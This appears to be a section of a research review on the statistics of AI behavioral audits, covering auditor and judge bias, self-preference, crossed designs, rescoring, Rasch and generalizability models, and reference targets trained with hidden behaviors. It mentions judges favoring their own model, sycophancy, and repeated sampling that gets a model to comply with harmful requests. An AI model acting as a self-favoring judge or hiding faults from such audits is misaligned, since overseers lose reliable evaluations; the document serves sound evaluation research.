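When Anthropic compares one Claude model with another, a Claude judge's preference for Claude models should have little effect on the result, but it could distort a comparison with a competitor's model. Slater and colleagues used a panel of GLM, MiniMax and Kimi, and none of the target models came from those families. This removes family preference but not a bias that all language models share.

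Nobody has measured self-preference in full audits with simulated tools. Most experiments concern the quality of answers, while an audit judge looks for bad behavior. Two results come closer. In 200 simulated medical consultations, Ansari and colleagues had an unrelated model play the patient for all eight models. The judges again favored their own conversations, by 0.5 to 0.6 places, about half as much as with single answers. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points for faults than for those that reward merits, and most of an audit judge's criteria deduct points for faults.

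If an audit judge favored itself as much as GPT-5 did on HealthBench, it would score its own bad behavior about 0.4 points lower on Petri's scale of 1 to 10. That is much smaller than the sycophancy gaps of 2.4 and 5.1 points that Slater and colleagues found between their two targets, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. With three judges from different developers, as in *Petri 2.0*, one judge related to the target would shift the average by only about 0.14 points.

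## Designs that separate the tester from the tested

When a score comes from one auditor and one judge, researchers cannot tell how much of it is due to the target. To find out, they can use several auditors and judges, hide names, give every target the same questions, rescore old transcripts, or test models whose faults they already know. Each method controls only part of the tester's influence.

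### Crossing auditors, targets and judges

In a crossed design, every auditor questions every target and every judge scores every transcript. Anthropic used this design for *Petri 2.0*. Its two auditors, Claude and GPT, each ran all 181 seed instructions, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored all the transcripts, which gave 1,086 scores per target.

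The design can show whether the gap between two targets depends on the auditor, but only if researchers report each auditor's scores separately. Anthropic's charts show averages over both auditors, which can hide a large interaction, as in these invented sycophancy scores:

| Target | Claude auditor | GPT auditor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |

X does better than Y with one auditor and worse with the other, so the two targets look equally sycophantic when their scores are averaged. A developer would want to know why the ranking reverses. Averaging also hides a difference between auditors in real data. Slater and colleagues measured a sycophancy gap between DeepSeek and Grok that averaged 3.7 points over both auditors but was more than twice as wide with one as with the other.

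The 1,086 scores also contain less information than 1,086 independent observations would. One odd transcript affects three scores, and one odd seed affects six. Each auditor ran each seed only once per target, so an unusual result could come from chance or from the way that auditor handles that seed with that target. Researchers would have to repeat some audits to tell the difference.

Adding a judge requires processing much less text than adding an auditor. When Gautam and colleagues used the same large model as auditor and judge, the target accounted for about 48% of the text that the models processed, the auditor for 34% and the judge for 18%. A second judge of that kind would add about 18% to the total. A second auditor would double it, because the target would have to answer a new set of questions and the judge score the answers.

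Crossing auditors with models does not correct for a habit that all the auditors share. If every auditor gives up after one refusal, none of them will find the faults that appear only under pressure.

### Hiding or swapping names

An auditor or judge that does not know which model is being tested cannot rely on that model's reputation. Researchers can leave the target's name out of the instructions and replace it wherever it appears in a transcript, for example where the target introduces itself. They can also give the judge a false name for the target in half the transcripts to measure how much the name affects its judgments. The test that varies an auditor's words and label separately measures how much the auditor's label affects the target.

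Hiding a model's name leaves its writing style intact. A trained classifier can identify a chatbot's model from a few turns of conversation, and the judges that ranked unnamed medical answers still favored their own. An unrelated model could rewrite all the transcripts in one style before the judge reads them, but this might change the evidence, for example by making a target's hesitant agreement sound firm.

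### Replaying one auditor's questions

Researchers can record the auditor's messages from one audit and send them to every target. This removes differences in what the targets are asked, but the recorded messages may not fit the new conversation. Suppose the original target refused to remove the refund limit, and the auditor replied, "All right, then make it temporary." A new target might instead ask who authorized the change, and the recorded reply would not answer that question.

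*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of voice assistants, calls this problem conversation drift. It avoids drift by giving every model the same recorded conversation, including the assistant's earlier replies, and scoring only the response to the final message. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which tests programs that choose a model to answer each message, does something similar with 3,996 recorded conversations. It also has a track with a live simulated user, because a request for clarification leads to different questions than a complete answer.

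A complete history keeps the conversation coherent, but the target has to continue from replies it did not write. It may notice this, or it may stay consistent with a refusal it would never have given. A target that would have approved the change immediately cannot do so, because the history already contains a refusal.

Both kinds of replay remove the auditor's ability to follow up, such as by pressing a target that hesitates. This loss can be large. Fixed conversations no longer revealed recent models retracting correct answers, but questioners that learned from the models' replies still did. Two targets that behave differently under pressure could look identical in a replay.

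Recorded questions may also be unfair to the target that first received them, because the auditor adapted them to that target's weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, built using the system under test, from transfer attacks, built using a different one. Replaying questions from an audit of model X to both X and model Y compares a direct attack on X with a transfer attack on Y. A fairer test would record audits of both models and give each model both sets of questions.

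Researchers can then compare the replays with live audits. If the gap between two targets is 2 points in live audits and 0.5 in replays, most of the live gap probably depends on how the auditor responded to each target. The gap could also have shrunk because the replayed conversations drifted, so researchers should check that they still made sense.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that falls between a fixed recording and an auditor that improvises freely. A language model reads the target's reply and notes, for example, whether the target asked a question or broke a rule. Ordinary code then chooses the next move from a fixed list, such as supplying information or pointing out a contradiction, and a language model puts that move into words. Two targets that make the same mistake in different words should therefore get the same follow-up. In the researchers'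 tests, a language model without these rules could drift from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. Because the simulated user can make only the moves its designers thought of, this method would suit comparing models better than searching for unknown faults.

### Scoring the same transcripts again

When a new judge scores old transcripts, only the judge changes, so any difference in the scores must come from the judges or from chance. Rescoring cannot show how the model would have answered questions the auditor never asked.

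Repeating the scoring with the same judge shows only that the judge is consistent. In a pilot with 20 responses, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that a judge gave identical scores both times, for a reliability coefficient of 1.000. A consistently bad judge would get the same coefficient. Technical faults can also make a judge look consistent. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated scores were at first exact copies because the service that ran the judges returned saved answers.

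Errors by a judge distort a comparison most when they differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with attack success rates, the share of attempts to draw out bad behavior that a judge counts as successful. In their example, two systems each misbehave in half of the attempts, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. The reason is that

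measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where h is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The example's figures imply that h is 76% and f is 16% for one system, and that h is 90% and f is 30% for the other. The judge's overall accuracy is the same, but it misses more failures in one system and raises more false alarms about the other.

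Researchers can correct for this if people label a sample of each target's replies. They use the sample to estimate h and f, then calculate

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f).

For the system with the lower score, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50. The correction needs separate labels for each target, because pooling them would hide the difference that causes the bias.

### How much a panel of judges adds

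A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The design effect formula for survey interviewers then gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

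9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

Some of these shared errors may have been reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about. But a similar pattern appears in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones when choosing between two responses, and 2.9 on a dataset about safety. A panel is still useful for spotting a judge whose verdicts are unusual.

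Changing the judges' task can help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score, they agreed so closely that one judge was enough to rank the systems reliably. A judge could also compare two targets' transcripts from the same seed. It should see each pair in both orders, because the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often in Anand's experiment. It should also be unrelated to either target, because side-by-side comparison increased self-preference in other research.

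### Targets with known faults

None of these methods shows whether the testers are right. To check that, researchers need targets whose behavior they already know, such as the deliberately altered models that Gautam and colleagues used.

Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest such collection. They trained 14 hidden behaviors into copies of two open-weight models and confirmed that each altered copy of the larger model showed its behavior more strongly than the original. An investigator that could only chat with the targets identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The rate fell to 30.9% when it could also read transcripts of Petri audits.

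The overall rates don't show how much the results varied by fault. With the Petri transcripts, the investigator recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it recognized a behavior concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Researchers can therefore use reference targets to learn which faults an auditor tends to miss, as long as they report the results for each fault.

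The investigator's success also depends on how researchers created the fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the faulty behavior, but the same tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. An auditor that detects most implanted faults may therefore not find faults that arose by accident.

Researchers also need clean targets to measure false alarms, because an auditor that flags every target for every problem would be of little use to a developer. Sheshadri and colleagues let the investigator make ten guesses and counted an attempt as successful if any of them was right, so the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without lowering its score.

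Anand checked for false differences by generating two independent sets of answers from the same system and comparing them as if they came from different systems. The usual method reported a significant difference 2.5% of the time, which is acceptably rare. An audit could likewise include one target twice under different code names. This check cannot reveal favoritism toward that target, because both entries would benefit equally.

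### Planning with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for deciding how many examiners, questions and repetitions a test needs. According to *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), older test theory lumps all error together, while this method divides it by source. Researchers first use a crossed pilot study to estimate how much error each source contributes, then calculate how precise other designs would be.

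When researchers compare targets, the main effects of auditors and judges cancel, so the remaining error has a variance of

error = σ²(TA)/a + σ²(TJ)/j + σ²(e)/n.

Here a is the number of auditors, j the number of judges and n the number of conversations per target. TA is the auditor-target interaction, TJ is the judge-target interaction, and e is everything else that varies between conversations. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the three-way interaction. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between targets:

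coefficient = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + error).

Suppose a pilot study gives variances of 1.0 for the target, 0.4 for TA, 0.1 for TJ and 2.0 for e. With one auditor, one judge and 100 conversations per target, the error is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.52 and the coefficient is 1.0/1.52, or about 0.66. The last column of the table gives the smallest statistically significant difference between two targets' scores, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error).

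| Auditors | Judges | Conversations per target | Error | Coefficient | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.520 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.320 | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 0.300 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 0.220 | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 0.170 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 1,000 with one auditor barely changes the coefficient, because the 0.4 and 0.1 stay the same. Dividing the original 100 conversations among four auditors raises it to 0.82. Even 20 conversations divided among four auditors give a higher coefficient than 1,000 with one.

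The table assumes the conversations are independent. If all four auditors ran the same 25 scenarios, the effect of a target's trouble with particular scenarios would be averaged over 25 scenarios instead of 100. Repeating scenarios is still worthwhile in a pilot study because it makes the auditors easier to compare.

A coefficient may also be high only because the targets differ a lot. If they were more alike, with a variance of 0.2 instead of 1.0, four auditors and 100 conversations would give a coefficient of 0.48 instead of 0.82, but the difference needed for significance would still be 1.3 points. Anand saw the same effect on one set of questions, where differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variation in scores but only 1.9% among ten leading models. He prefers to report the smallest difference a test can detect because it does not depend on the variance between systems, which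 he could not estimate precisely from his data.

To find out whether a target passes a fixed threshold, researchers also have to add two terms to the error, the variance of the auditors' main effects divided by the number of auditors and the variance of the judges' main effects divided by the number of judges.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small crossed pilot because the largest source of error varies between tasks. In one safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the judges' instructions for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination many times would cut it by only another 5% but cost 120 times as much.

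Messing also shows why a large study with one judge can mislead. He used votes on pairs of chatbot answers to calculate ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one wording of its instructions. With 2,000 pairs, the intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. This was worse than with 100 pairs, because the extra data narrowed each interval around a single judge's result.

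### Correcting scores with the many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory shows how many testers a study needs. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how much each tester raises or lowers scores, and corrects for it. It is an extension of the method that placed British medical examiners on one scale of strictness. For an audit, it could take the form

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ + α − γ − τ(k).

P(k) is the probability that the judge gives score k, and P(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. The target's tendency to misbehave is θ, the auditor's skill at drawing out misbehavior is α, the judge's leniency is γ, and the difficulty of moving up from score k−1 to k is τ(k).

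If θ is 1, α and γ are both 0.5 and τ(6) is 1, the right side is zero, so scores of 5 and 6 are equally likely. If a more skillful auditor with an α of 1.5 replaces the first, the right side is 1 and a 6 becomes about 2.7 times as likely as a 5. The target has not changed, so in the model the higher score is due to the auditor.

With this correction, a developer that replaces its auditor can still compare old and new scores, provided both auditors have tested some of the same models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to summary ratings by language models and people, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses it alongside generalizability theory for essays. These studies cover only judging, so adding a term for the auditor goes beyond what they did.

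Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* states that the Rasch model treats the influences as independent and adds them together. This is an important weakness for audits because it leaves no room for an interaction between auditor and target. The sycophancy results from Slater and colleagues show the problem, even on the ordinary scale. Adding the average effects of auditor and target predicts a score of 6.4 when GPT-5.6 audits DeepSeek, but the actual score was 5.7. The predictions for the other three pairs are also off by about 0.7 points.

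*Rating the Raters* (2026) advises treating such a mismatch as information about the raters or the test, not as a reason to adjust the statistical model until it fits. One known cause is a rater who is stricter with some subjects than with others, which *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) includes among five effects to check for. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also warns that assuming constant strictness may be unrealistic. Researchers can add a term to the statistical model for each pair of auditor and target. If those terms are large, no single correction for the auditor will be fair to every target.

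### Few auditors and shared errors

Both methods depend on estimates that a small study cannot provide. With two auditors and two targets, the data contain only one independent measure of the interaction. Even if chance variation were negligible and the interaction effects followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their variance would run from about a fifth of the estimate to about 1,000 times it. A study of that size could not estimate the 0.4 in the planning example with useful precision.

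Ten targets would narrow the interval to about 0.5–3.3 times the estimate, and four auditors with ten targets would narrow it to 0.6–1.9 times. Even with ten targets, a study with only two auditors could mislead if they were unusually alike.

The formulas also treat auditors as a random sample from a larger population, but researchers choose from a few leading models, many of them trained on similar data. Messing treats judges as fixed because researchers pick them deliberately and usually do not want to generalize to all possible judges. If auditors are treated the same way, a result for two auditors applies only to those two. To predict what a third auditor would find, researchers need to include the interaction in the margin of error.

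A shared bias is harder to deal with because it can make a study look more reliable than it is. Suppose that, in the planning example, the auditors' interactions with targets have a correlation of 0.3. All the auditors would underrate some of the same targets, and the calculation would treat this shared error as a real difference between targets. With four auditors, one judge and 100 conversations, the study would report a coefficient of about 0.85 when the true figure was 0.76. Adding more auditors of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, but using reference targets or human testers might.

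### Searching for the worst case and comparing targets

A developer who wants to know the worst thing a target might do should use the strongest auditor available and let it try many times. One confirmed failure is enough to show that the target can fail. Comparing two targets requires the same auditors, number of attempts and stopping rules. The strongest auditor may be a poor choice for comparisons, since it can make every target fail and leave no difference to measure, as GPT-5 nearly did in SimpleAudit.

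Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must measure comparable things, and they must measure them accurately. Published comparisons often break the condition of comparability by allowing different numbers of attempts. In one, a method that sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one had a success rate of 89%. Its rival had a rate of 31%, but it got only one response to each request. If every response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

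1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The researchers tested how often repetition alone would get a model to comply with harmful requests. They sent each request to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, and the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best specialized attack in an earlier study had a success rate of 88%, although the two studies used different judges.

Audits can have the same problem when an auditor restarts conversations. Suppose two targets each have a 10% chance of misbehaving in any branch. If the auditor tries two branches with the first target and nine with the second, the first has a 19% chance of misbehaving at least once and the second has a 61% chance. Researchers who score the worst branch should therefore use the same number of branches for every target.

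Accuracy depends on the requests as well as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules. They found that answering one would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. Each auditor writes its own requests, so two auditors may apply different ideas of what counts as harmful. Someone should check that a sample of each auditor's requests asked for the behavior under test.

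### What a report should disclose

Readers can assess an audit only if they know who conducted it and how. Anand examined papers that used model judges to compare systems. About 91% named the judge, but only 46% reported any uncertainty and only 20% reported whether they had repeated the evaluation. Papers on audits should also name the auditor, and they should give the exact version, the date and the reasoning settings for both the judge and the auditor.

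The report should include the instructions, the turn limit and any material the auditor could read. Small technical choices also affect results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one model with several reasonable configurations, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message.

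Researchers should report the number of refusals for each pair of auditor and target, list provider blocks separately, and explain how they scored both. A single total could hide that an auditor refused mostly with one target. The counts also let readers work out how much the missing conversations could change the result.

Reports should give scores for every pairing of auditor and target, not just an overall average. Slater and colleagues do this, giving the number of conversations, the average score and a confidence interval for each pairing. Reports should also give each judge's scores and, where possible, include the transcripts so that others can rescore them. Gautam and colleagues recommend listing claims that the results do not support, such as the claim that a model is safe in general.

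The margin of error should cover differences between auditors as well as between conversations. If a study used only one auditor, its report should say that the margin excludes variation between auditors. Related conversations should not be counted as independent. *Alignment Forecasting* acknowledges that one of its analyses treated 1,500 audits as independent, although they covered only 15 kinds of failure with 100 seeds each and the scores clustered by kind. Its average scores for different versions of the model ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04, so an understated margin of error could easily make one version look better than another.
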